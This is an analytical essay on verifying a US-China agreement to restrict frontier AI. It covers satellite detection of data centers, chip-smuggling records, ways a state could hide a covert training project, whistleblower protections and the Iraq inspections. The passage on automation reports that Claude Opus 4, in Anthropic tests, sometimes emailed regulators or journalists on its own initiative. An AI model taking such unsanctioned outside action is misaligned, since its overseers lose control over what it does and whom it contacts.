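Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group builds its public database of AI data centers. Its researchers usually learn of a site from a company announcement, a news story, social media or another database. For example, they learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from The New York Times. Knowing only the county, they searched satellite images for freshly cleared land, found some large buildings, and recognized the design from an Amazon site in Indiana.

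Three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse: rows of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. From the number and size of the fans, the researchers estimate how much heat the site can remove and therefore how much power its computers can draw. Where they had another figure for comparison, their estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of it.

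Permits supply much of the other information. Backup generators burn diesel, so an American operator normally needs an air quality permit, which gives the number of generators and their capacity. The application may also include blueprints and the owner's name. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six separate estimates of the power each building could draw, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts.

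FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* includes a case in which overhead imagery revealed a violation, though only of a local permit. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data center in Memphis, but by April 2025 aerial photographs showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

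A satellite could have counted those 35 turbines equally well in Tennessee or Inner Mongolia. But the count revealed a violation only because people knew from a permit that the limit was 15. In Tennessee, somebody was also free to hire an airplane, and the neighbors were free to complain. An arms agreement could replace the permit by making each government declare its data centers, so that a rival could compare satellite images with the declarations, but it could not replace neighbors who are free to complain.

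### Finding Chinese sites

The best public study of a Chinese AI data center was done almost entirely from above.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, examined a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Satellite images show that builders demolished villages to make room for it. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. The buildings in the north zone have few cooling towers, so they probably hold ordinary servers. Four buildings in the other two zones have many, enough to cool about 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

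The images also showed which buildings were running. Water vapor hung over one cooling tower, and colored "ghosts" elsewhere in the picture showed that fans were turning. Cottier and Bye estimated how many chips were inside from estimates of Huawei's chip sales, assuming a four-month lag between sale and use. They arrived at about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model, equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90 percent range 36,000 to 141,000). That makes Horinger one of China's largest AI sites, with about 7 percent of the computing power of the largest American one, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

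Two people using commercial imagery estimated the capacity of a major Huawei campus in China to within a factor of about two, which is evidence against premise 5. But Huawei was not hiding the campus. Its own documents describe the servers there, and a public disclosure implied that the fourth building was finished but not yet operating in September.

China has been advertising Inner Mongolia as a computing hub. People's Daily's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) reports that the region's computing capacity nearly quadrupled in under two years. In *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia*, Tan, Ontiveros and colleagues (2026) describe a September tour of a campus planned for up to 800 megawatts. They found none of the local opposition to data centers that is now common in Texas. A government that wanted to hide a site would stop the tours and publicity, and it would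 not face local protests.

### How much of each country's computing power researchers can locate

As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing power, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. Epoch AI does not break this figure down by country, but coverage for each country can be roughly estimated.

Most of the sites are American, and according to IFP, a Washington think tank, about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. If all the sites were American, the database would cover about 46/75, or 61 percent, of the American total. The true share is a little lower because some sites are abroad.

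Globaia's *The Build-out* counts three Chinese sites among the 86 in the database earlier this year. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites probably match Horinger or slightly exceed it. If those two and Horinger are the three, together they have about 250,000 H100-equivalents. China had around 2 million at the end of 2025, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling. On those figures, the database covers about an eighth of China's computing power, and probably less, because China has added chips since then.

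Some of the gap between 60 percent and 12 percent has causes other than closed states being better at hiding things. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, point out that most of the primary sources are in Chinese and that several of the largest data center landlords have never listed on a stock exchange. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, has nevertheless mapped more than 1,000 Chinese data centers of all kinds, with over 24 gigawatts of capacity. Before that, published estimates of the country's capacity differed by a factor of 15. An intelligence agency with enough Chinese speakers could presumably close much of the gap.

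Openness makes a bigger difference to detecting planned sites than existing ones. A permit application reveals an American site before construction starts, while a satellite can show nothing until the land is cleared. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the figures for existing Chinese systems as a lower bound, and it left China out of a chart of planned AI clusters because it had too little information. Tan and colleagues report that the first 120 megawatts of the campus they visited took less than a year to build. A rival relying on satellites might therefore have less than a year between the first visible sign and the start of training.

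### What satellites miss

FAS concludes that satellite images are much better for watching a known site than for finding an unknown one. Its other case study is a large data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, which the company Khazna announced in October 2024. An image from May 2024 shows some storage units and two fenced construction yards, which could have become almost anything. Once FAS knew the location, it could check the company's statements against satellite images, even though the Emirates are not an open state. Khazna reported in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed that the foundations were not.

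Smaller sites are harder to identify. FAS limits its method to data centers of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings with no distinctive features. Epoch AI warns that many sites under 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing power. Some standard Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside, though they can hold tens of thousands of chips.

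Ordinary satellite cameras record visible and near-infrared light, so they cannot see through a roof. Thermal cameras might help, since a building full of running chips gives off a lot of heat even if its owner has disguised the cooling units. Many factories are hot too, so heat alone would not identify a data center. In March 2026, the commercial operator SatVu launched a thermal satellite that can distinguish details about 3.5 meters across. FAS leaves testing thermal detection to future research.

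Governments have better satellites than researchers and can afford to photograph a whole province repeatedly. This makes clouds and cost less of a problem, but it helps less with interpretation. American analysts noticed Syria's reactor building years before they knew what it was. However, modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in a given space as the industry average, as Cottier and Bye note, so converting an old data center for AI would normally require adding a lot of cooling. If an agreement required states to declare every such building, an undeclared building with many cooling towers on its roof would be a reason to ask for an inspection.

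### Following the chips

Most of the best AI chips come from a few companies outside China, whose sales records Beijing does not control. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of these chips to China. Efforts to evade the restrictions are the closest thing to a trial run for a covert AI project.

In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) traced some of the evasion for C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Trade data showed another 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, passing through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Kondi also examined Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware and whose ultimate owners may have ties to China.

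The evidence of the university purchases came from Chinese government records. Closed states often find suppliers by publishing tenders, and the Chinese military does too. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on three years of the military's published requests for AI systems. But an agency that was breaking an arms agreement would be unlikely to seek suppliers this way.

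The records Kondi found also cover very little of the trade. At the roughly $30,000 a chip that the universities paid, the 50 shipments contained around 450 chips, so the two routes together account for roughly 500. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total. Its 90 percent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Nearly 300,000 of the smuggled H100-equivalents appear in indictments and investigative journalism.

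American prosecutors and journalists exposed a lot of chip smuggling into China without help from any Chinese newspaper. As with Libya's centrifuge parts, this sign depends on the openness of the countries the chips pass through. However, outsiders can learn that chips have entered China without learning where they are. The median estimate of the smuggled chips' computing capacity is eight times that of Horinger. Most of those chips are probably used for commercial work in ordinary data centers, but outsiders do not know which ones.

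### How much China could hide

The estimate that China could divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power comes from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow the development of superintelligence. Both countries license chip sales and send inspectors to the factories. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post on the scenario, says inspectors would find most existing chips because they sit in enormous data centers, and would trace the rest through the customer records of Nvidia and its manufacturer, TSMC. AI Futures Project expects these methods to locate 98.5 percent of existing chips.

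The range of 0.1 to 1.4 percent is an 80 percent interval, which leaves a one-in-five chance that the true figure lies outside it. The estimate assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal and does so competently, and that the United States carries out the paper's recommended policies competently too. The last assumption is strong, given how many chips have gotten past American export controls. But China has opposed those controls, whereas in the scenario it helps run the licensing system.

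The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. In one branch, the covert project has about 500,000, which would be huge by today's standards, at six times the size of Horinger. AI Futures Project still expects it to make slow progress, because roughly 100 million H100-equivalents, 200 times as many, would be doing AI research openly.

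Whether 500,000 H100-equivalents could stay hidden depends partly on the type of chip, because less efficient chips need more power. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 2 has 1.475 million H100-equivalents and draws 1,246 megawatts, which works out to about 0.85 kilowatts each. At that rate, the covert project would need around 420 megawatts. Horinger's chips are far less efficient. If its four buildings have similar capacities, the three in operation need roughly 2.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, and the same project would need more than 1,300 megawatts. Chips will be more efficient by 2029, but a project of this size in one place would still be hard to miss.

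The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers wrote the draft agreement on superintelligence discussed earlier, has a different reply to the objection that countries would cheat. It thinks developers are not on course to learn how to control superintelligent AI before they build it. If MIRI is right, a government that secretly built such an AI would probably lose control of it, and would be no safer than the countries it had deceived. V in the deterrence formula would then be negative, and a government that understood this would comply even if it were sure of escaping detection.

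This works only on leaders who agree with MIRI about the danger. A president who trusted the country's scientists to keep control would still see a large gain. So would one who planned to stop at a system that was very good at designing weapons but well short of superintelligence. MIRI's draft therefore also includes monitoring of chips and training.

### Smaller, scattered and homemade

A government planning to cheat would try to avoid using one enormous site. Training used to require all the chips to be in one place because they exchange huge amounts of data. Clark (2025) describes research at Google DeepMind that cut the communication needed between separate data centers by a factor of 100. He warns that much AI policy assumes governments can control AI by watching large data centers, and that training across many sites breaks this assumption.

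A covert project that needed 420 megawatts could use nine sites of just under 50 megawatts each. China already has more than a thousand data centers, so nine more would not stand out. With Horinger's chips, the project would need about 27 sites, which would be much harder to arrange because each additional site needs a power connection and technicians and adds another chance of a mistake. The sites would also have to exchange data, which a foreign agency might intercept, although DeepMind's method reduces the traffic between them.

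Better algorithms reduce the size of the project itself. Suppose the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year. A project that needs 400 megawatts when an agreement is signed needs only 50 three years later, and satellites that could have found it at the start no longer can. The plan in *AI 2040* makes this problem worse in one respect, because it makes all AI research public, so a covert project can use every new idea. *AI 2040* accepts this, and proposes that permitted AI advance mainly through more computing power, which a covert project cannot copy.

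Strict limits, like better algorithms, make violations smaller and harder to see by satellite. MIRI's draft forbids training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. A thousand H100s could exceed that in little more than a month while using about a megawatt, and no satellite would identify them. For violations this small, records of who bought the chips matter much more than satellite images.

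China could get around that record by making its own chips. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, by the estimates Cottier and Bye use, and Horinger had taken only about 11 percent of that stock by August. No foreign company has a list of the other customers. For now, shortages limit Huawei's production, and the main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output in 2028 would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its whole domestic supply.

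Domestic production equal to eleven percent of Nvidia's output in 2028 would still far exceed what a covert project of 500,000 H100-equivalents needs, so it is the most serious of these three problems in the long run. It would leave foreign intelligence with few suppliers to recruit, as in the Soviet case. Huawei's chips leave less of a paper trail, but their inefficiency partly offsets this because they need more electricity and cooling, which satellites can detect.

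### Seeing what the chips are doing

Finding a data center does not reveal its use, because the same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions, and the rooftop fans run in both cases. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that rivals' progress in AI is hard to observe. Missiles need flight tests before anyone can trust them, and those tests are visible from far away, whereas a government can test an AI model in the same building where it trained the model.

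ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* similarly argues that, without rules requiring sellers to identify their customers, Washington cannot know how China is using its existing computing power. Epoch AI often cannot tell who is using an American data center either, because the contracts between AI developers and the companies that rent them computers are frequently secret.

Hacking could provide direct evidence of covert training. A secret training project generates plans, code, test results and many messages, and an intruder would need only a few of them to prove a violation. Israel got its proof about Syria's reactor from a traveling official's computer. Censorship and control over newspapers don't stop intruders, so in principle this sign hardly depends on regime type.

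In practice, detection depends partly on the target's security, and American developers have a poor reputation for it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that their culture and finances prevent them from adopting the security the technology needs, and that they may come to depend on hardware the Chinese government has compromised. The warning is about theft and sabotage, but an intruder who can steal a model can also learn that it exists, so poor security at American developers makes an American violation easier for China to detect.

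A covert project would presumably be more careful than a commercial laboratory. Its managers could cut its computers off from the internet, and a state that can order companies and their staff to comply could impose this quickly. But isolation makes it harder to spread training over many sites and to use the latest outside research. Hacked evidence can also expose its source, and the accused government can call it a forgery.

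### A covert American project

*AI 2040* gives its range for a Chinese project hiding from the United States, while MIRI's reply applies to every country alike. An American project hiding from China would be quite different, mainly because the United States starts with much more computing power.

China has about 11 percent of the world's AI computing power when measured by electricity use, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. Diverting 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's total would take between 1 and 13 percent of China's own. If the United States could hide the same fraction of its 75 percent, it would be hiding between 0.7 and almost 10 percent of the world's total. These are today's shares applied to an estimate for 2029, and there is no particular reason to think the two countries could hide equal fractions. Still, diverting a given amount of computing power would take a much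 larger share of China's total than of America's.

An American project might not need a new building. A third of Colossus 2 would supply about 500,000 H100-equivalents, six times as many as all of Horinger. If the government quietly took over part of a known site, there would be no new permit, cleared land or protest, and Chinese satellite images would show the same roof as before.

This weakens the usual argument that American openness would expose a covert program. Permits and local newspapers are good at revealing buildings. When the National Security Agency built a large data center in Bluffdale, Utah, in the early 2010s, the press reported its location, cost and power supply. The Salt Lake Tribune also obtained the town's records of the data center's water use, but neither the coverage nor the records revealed what the computers were doing.

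China would also lack one of the signs that America has, because the chip records outside Beijing's reach are mostly in the United States and Taiwan, where American officials can request them and Chinese officials cannot. The plan in *AI 2040* would correct this by having both countries help audit the chip factories. Without such access, China would have to rely on customs data, company accounts and any information it could steal.

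Company accounts might be the most useful of these. A company that stopped renting out a third of its largest data center would lose a lot of revenue, and investors would want to know why. The government could make up the difference, perhaps through a classified contract, but the payment would have to appear somewhere in the company's income. Chinese analysts who noticed it would have grounds for suspicion, but to prove a violation they would still need to break into the company's network or find an insider willing to talk.

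## People who could report covert AI work

An insider who wants to expose a covert AI project needs someone to tell and some hope of staying safe afterward. American and European lawmakers have recently given AI employees more protection, but nearly all of it is for people who report a company to a government, and in a covert state program the government itself is breaking the agreement.

### The United States

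In 2024 OpenAI's departing employees learned that they could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed a promise never to criticize the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, refused to sign, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists published them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the largest AI models from punishing certain employees who report dangers or using contracts to silence them. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, but they must reasonably believe that the company has broken the act or that its work could cause a catastrophe, such as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The biggest developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports.

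SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. This leaves out most engineers and technicians, who have to rely on an older California law that protects workers who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities. SB 53 also sets no limit on training compute, so exceeding a treaty's limit would not by itself violate the act. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

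The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in Congress, would go further by protecting current and former workers and contractors throughout the country, including those who report AI dangers to national security. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties, but Congress has not passed it. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that some American whistleblower statutes only let people sue over retaliation, while others also pay them a reward. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill offers a reward.

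Different rules apply to classified projects. Someone who works for an intelligence agency can report serious lawbreaking to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. In August 2019 an intelligence officer used this procedure to report President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress on the Justice Department's advice. Atkinson told the committees that a complaint existed, and it became public about six weeks after the officer filed it. Trump fired Atkinson the following April.

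That was quick, but it depended on one official's persistence, and any inspector general today knows that Atkinson was later fired. The insider must also have something unlawful to report. The Constitution makes ratified treaties part of American law, but presidents often make agreements with other governments that are only political commitments, such as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If an AI agreement took that form, an insider who knew of a secret training run might struggle to show that anyone had broken the law.

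None of these procedures lets an American tell a foreign inspector about classified work. Giving defense secrets to a foreign government can bring life imprisonment, and in some cases death. Unless Congress changed the law, an insider who reported such work to a treaty's inspectors could face the same charge as a spy.

### The European Union

In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office opened an encrypted, anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the EU's AI Act. The EU's general whistleblower rules have covered such reports since August 2026 and are broader than California's. They protect contractors, suppliers, former staff and job applicants, and they make the employer prove that a dismissal was not retaliation. They also protect people who go to the press if the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger.

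This would help little against a covert government project. The AI Act does not apply to AI built solely for military or national security purposes, or to research on a model before anyone sells it or puts it to use. The whistleblower rules also leave each country's laws on classified information in place. A French engineer would be protected for reporting that a company had skipped a required safety test, but not for revealing a secret training run by the defense ministry.

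### China

Chinese law encourages people to report wrongdoing, but only to the state. China's state secrets law, revised in 2024, covers secrets in science and technology. The revision added rules on "work secrets", which are not officially state secrets but could do harm if leaked. People with access to state secrets need permission to go abroad, and they face limits on travel and new jobs for some time after they leave their posts. In 2023 China also widened its legal definition of spying to include passing on any documents or data that bear on national security, classified or not.

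In China, supplying secrets to a foreign organization usually brings five to ten years in prison, but courts can impose the death penalty in the gravest cases. In March 2025 the Ministry of State Security announced a death sentence for a former research institute engineer, identified only as Liu, who had sold secrets to foreign intelligence. Citizens have a legal duty to report spying, and since 2022 the ministry has offered more than 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) for the most valuable tips. If an engineer tells a colleague about plans to pass secrets abroad, the colleague therefore has both a legal duty and a financial incentive to report him.

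Leaving the country has also become harder for the people who know most about Chinese AI. Under rules that took effect on 15 September 2026, the authorities can stop citizens who endanger "industrial or technological security" from going abroad, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist quoted in the article, warned that officials can define such offenses vaguely and change the definition easily.

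Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives in China now need approval even for a short holiday abroad. 吳 (2026), in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*, summarizes that report for Taiwanese readers. Top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek already needed approval to travel, and China has long had similar rules for nuclear scientists. The family rule is not a complete ban, and it is unclear how many families it covers. 吳 adds that some observers suspect its real purpose is to stop whole families from fleeing.

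The official motive for China's exit restrictions may be mostly commercial. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни* (2026) links the concern about losing talent to Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI company Manus, which Beijing forced Meta to undo. But the restrictions would hinder a defector just as much whatever the motive. Taiwan's nuclear informant got away because the CIA could bring his wife and children out too. Bloomberg also expects the policy to push ambitious specialists to decide early in their careers whether to stay or leave. Those who leave early will know little about any secret project that starts later.

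Some Chinese insiders speak up despite intimidation. On 30 December 2019, the Wuhan doctor Li Wenliang warned colleagues in a private chat about an illness resembling SARS. Screenshots spread within hours, so the secret was already out when the police made him sign a reprimand four days later. But many other doctors could see the patients Li wrote about, and he had not meant to inform the public, let alone a foreign government.

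### Thirty people who spoke up

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* contains the best evidence on who reports wrongdoing and why. The researchers drew 30 cases at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and the other from the Government Accountability Project, a Washington group that supports whistleblowers. They used interviews, press reports and academic work to record 58 facts about each case. The cases date from 1978 to 2020, and a fifth come from the intelligence world.

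At least 87 percent of these people seemed to have a moral motive, usually mixed with others. At least a third had a grudge, and money played a part for 27 percent. Between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation, most often harassment or dismissal, and four received death threats. The study gives ranges where its sources left some cases unclear. Only four of the 30, or 13 percent, sought anonymity. The authorities later identified two of them, Chelsea Manning and the NSA contractor Reality Winner.

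Famous whistleblowers are less likely to have stayed anonymous, so the 13 percent figure is probably too low for whistleblowers in general. The finding about motives is better supported. The researchers cite a separate study of people who reported drug companies and stood to receive 15 to 25 percent of any money recovered. Those people also put integrity, justice and altruism first among their motives. But the 30 cases include nobody who saw wrongdoing and kept quiet, so they cannot show what share of insiders would report it.

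At least two-thirds of the 30 first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it. Under an arms agreement, that would be soon enough to expose a covert program that needed three years to succeed.

The sample comes mostly from open states. The United States accounts for 73 percent of the cases, partly because the Washington group works mainly with Americans. Only one of the cases the study discusses by name concerns a dictatorship. In 2004, Mukesh Kapila, a British official who headed the United Nations mission in Sudan, told the press about mass killings in Darfur. He worked for the UN rather than the Sudanese government, and he could leave the country.

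The moral motive probably exists in closed states too, since many Soviet germ-weapons scientists objected to their work, but they had no way to act on it. Half of the 30 whistleblowers first complained within their own organization, and at least 83 percent eventually went to someone outside it. A Chinese engineer who complained internally about a secret project would draw the security services' attention, and one who then went to a foreign inspector would be committing a crime. The retaliation figures don't apply to China either, because most of the 30 risked their careers, while a Chinese engineer would risk prison or worse. The figures may not apply to weapons secrets even in a democracy, as Mordechai Vanunu's 18-year sentence in Israel suggests.

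If closed states have few whistleblowers mainly because people there have nowhere safe to go, a treaty that gave them a safe place to go could raise the disclosure rate substantially. Several proposals for AI agreements try to do this.

### What treaties could offer

MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, has the most detailed provisions for whistleblowers. The treaty's technical body would run a confidential reporting channel and accept anonymous reports. Governments could not dismiss, threaten or imprison people who used it, or restrict their movement, and contracts requiring silence would be void. Member states would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum and safe passage. Mistreating a whistleblower would violate the agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no similar provisions,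 but the asylum offer has precedents in American law. A 1949 law let the United States admit up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law set aside up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union.

In their July 2025 report, Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer has declared to inspectors, so that employees would recognize a false declaration. The report also proposes that employees regularly meet inspectors in person. If everyone has to attend, going to a meeting does not mark anyone as an informer.

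*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, from June 2026, catalogs 28 measures and puts whistleblowers first among those for finding covert projects. It proposes rewards modeled on those of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties their tips produce. It also proposes that national leaders declare that joining a secret AI project is a serious offense, even when a superior orders it.

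All these measures ask more of a closed state than of an open one.

| Measure | What a closed state would have to permit | Could it defeat the measure by intimidation? |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous reporting channel | Private contact between citizens and a foreign body | Largely, if people doubt that they are anonymous |
| Ban on retaliation | Foreign scrutiny of dismissals and arrests | Largely, since it could punish people on other charges |
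| Asylum for insiders and families | Free exit for people who know secrets | Yes, unless the family is already abroad |
| Interviews with a home-state official present | Foreigners questioning its scientists | Yes |
| Regular private meetings with inspectors | The same, without an official in the room | Partly |
| Rewards | Citizens taking foreign money for secrets | Largely, since money is little use to a prisoner |
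| Leaders' orders to report violations | A public statement | Yes, if staff receive different orders in private |

China would have to suspend much of its present law to comply with MIRI's draft. Stopping a whistleblower's family at the airport, for instance, would violate it. The rule would have some value even if China broke it, because heavy pressure on well-known people is hard to hide. If dozens of leading researchers stopped traveling or refused interviews, a rival would notice, much as Georgy Flyorov noticed in 1942 that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. But this would only give the rival a reason to suspect covert work.

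Such a refusal proves little about whether a government is cheating, as Iraq showed. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors the right to interview Iraqis in private, or abroad with their families. The chief inspector, Hans Blix, reported that by 7 March 2003 the inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews and only ten had accepted on the inspectors' terms, seven of them in the previous week. Iraq turned out to have no active program to build weapons of mass destruction, so most of those who refused were probably frightened scientists with little to reveal.

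Both MIRI's draft and the June 2026 paper would let a researcher's own government oversee interviews, to prevent misconduct by foreign interviewers. In a closed state, the researcher would then have to answer in front of someone they have reason to fear. Private meetings like those Baker and colleagues propose would be better, though a government could still threaten the whole staff beforehand. Better lie detectors might help, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them, because governments could abuse them.

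The proposed orders from national leaders have a weak precedent. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a 1973 directive in which the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. The survey that followed missed shellfish toxin stored in the CIA's own vault.

Other governments would have to fund any rewards for whistleblowers. The SEC pays its whistleblowers out of fines, but a state that broke an AI agreement would probably not pay one. MIRI's draft leaves rewards out and notes that they might look like paying citizens to betray their country. Rewards would also attract bad tips. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and gave awards to 47 people. A treaty body would have to sort through honest mistakes and deliberately false reports, some of which might come from a rival's intelligence service.

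Two other clauses in MIRI's draft could undermine its protections. One requires the consensus of an executive council to inspect a suspected site, and the council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. The other requires the treaty body to pass everything it receives to both governments unfiltered. A separate clause protects whistleblowers' identities, but when only a few dozen people know about a project, the details in a report may reveal who wrote it, so a Chinese insider would be safer telling an American diplomat than the treaty's hotline.

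### Fewer people to tell

Building a leading AI model has so far taken hundreds of people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these lists probably leave out many others, such as the technicians who maintain data centers. Fewer people will likely need to understand a project as AI does more of the work.

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, argue that AI companies have a strong incentive to automate the work of their own researchers, which is their scarcest and most valuable labor. They also expect companies to keep more of their most advanced systems for internal use. When they wrote, Google was using AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*,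 a covert project needs human experts as well as compute until AI can do the research itself, and only compute after that.

Covert AI work would still need people to give the orders, supervise the AI systems, and build and repair the data center. But a technician may not know what the chips are doing, and a government would choose the few who do know partly for their loyalty. Senior people don't always stay silent, however, since at least a third of the people in the 30-case study were executives.

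Automation would reduce detection most in open states, because insiders contribute most to detection there. In the earlier worked example, the gap in detection between the open and the closed state almost vanished when the program had only 100 insiders. An American program run largely by AI could therefore be almost as hard to expose as a Chinese one.

AI systems might take over some of the reporting as well as the research. In tests that Anthropic described in 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to email regulators or journalists when it came across apparent fraud. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require developers to train AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A government that meant to cheat could leave out this training or reverse it, but it would need people to do that, and they could reveal it.

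## What the asymmetry does to an agreement

Governments think about cheating before they sign an agreement as well as afterward. If an open state is easier to catch cheating than a closed one, it has reason to fear that it will be the only one to comply. A closed state will have trouble proving that it complies, even when it does.

### The fear of complying alone

In the earlier example, with a 50 percent chance of outside detection, only the closed state did better by cheating. An open state that works this out will expect its rival to start a covert program and to have a 47 percent chance of finishing it undetected. It may refuse to sign, or sign and run a small secret program of its own as insurance.

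Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint makes sense only for a state that is confident its rival is also constrained. A closed state can lack that confidence too, since Chinese satellites would probably miss an American project inside a known data center.

The fear matters less if a state could recover quickly after catching its rival cheating, for instance by restarting its own research on chips it had kept in working order. An agreement that required destroying those chips would remove that option.

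### How much silence proves

Suppose a rival starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that a state is cheating, and then sees no sign of it for three years. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the remaining suspicion:

P(cheating, given silence) = 0.1(1 − q) / [0.1(1 − q) + 0.9],

where q is the detection probability. The formula assumes that an honest state never causes a false alarm.

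In a group of 1,000 imaginary states, 100 cheat. If q is 73 percent, as for the open state in the example, 27 cheaters escape notice and make up about 3 percent of the 927 states that look innocent. If q is 53 percent, as for the closed state, 47 cheaters escape notice and make up about 5 percent of the 947 that look innocent.

The difference between 3 and 5 percent is small because satellites and other outside channels account for much of the chance of detection in both countries. If only insiders could reveal a program, suspicion of the open state would fall to about 6 percent, while suspicion of the closed state would still be 9.5 percent, almost where it began. Even with outside channels, it would take just over five years of silence to bring suspicion of the closed state down to 3 percent, and a three-year program would have finished by then.

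A rival's initial suspicion can matter more than the suspect's openness. A rival that starts out 90 percent sure there is a covert program will still be 71 percent sure after three years of silence from the open state and 81 percent sure after three years from the closed one. If the rival also believes the suspect is unusually good at hiding things, silence will hardly change its mind. American intelligence agencies reasoned about Iraq in roughly this way.

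### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

UN weapons inspectors left Iraq in late 1998. By then Iraq had no active program to build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In November 2002 the Security Council declared Iraq in breach of its obligations, sent inspectors back and gave the government a few weeks to declare everything it had. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found no such weapons.

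Coe and Vaynman (2019) write in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that American intelligence based its belief that Iraq was still pursuing the weapons almost entirely on presumption. Iraq had concealed so much before 1995 that the lack of direct evidence did not surprise the analysts.

In *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer examines why Iraq could not change outsiders' minds. She describes a government that expected to suffer whether it confessed or not. New admissions made the UN less likely to lift sanctions, and so did continued denial. By 2002, admitting to past lies could also strengthen the case for war.

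In *Cheaters Dilemma*, a talk at Oxford, Braut-Hegghammer (2023) drew on captured records and the private papers of Iraqi officials and scientists. In early 2002, the Iraqi government considered answering its accusers by publishing its old weapons declarations in newspapers. Officials objected that this would expose former suppliers, break nonproliferation rules and disclose military details of Iraq's missiles. She found nobody in this correspondence objecting that publication would reveal a current program.

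Iraq's new declaration ran to thousands of pages, but officials had removed some historical information they had declared before, because they feared it might look like a new violation. They told staff to admit inspectors even without an Iraqi escort. They also told them never to mention nerve gas in their communications, in case somebody misunderstood. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell played the Security Council an intercepted order of this kind as evidence that Iraq was hiding something.

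Some questions had no complete answer because Iraq had secretly destroyed many of its weapons in 1991 instead of handing them over, which made the quantities impossible to verify. Braut-Hegghammer reports that the chief inspector, Hans Blix, thought Iraq's proposals for settling the main questions could have worked within months.

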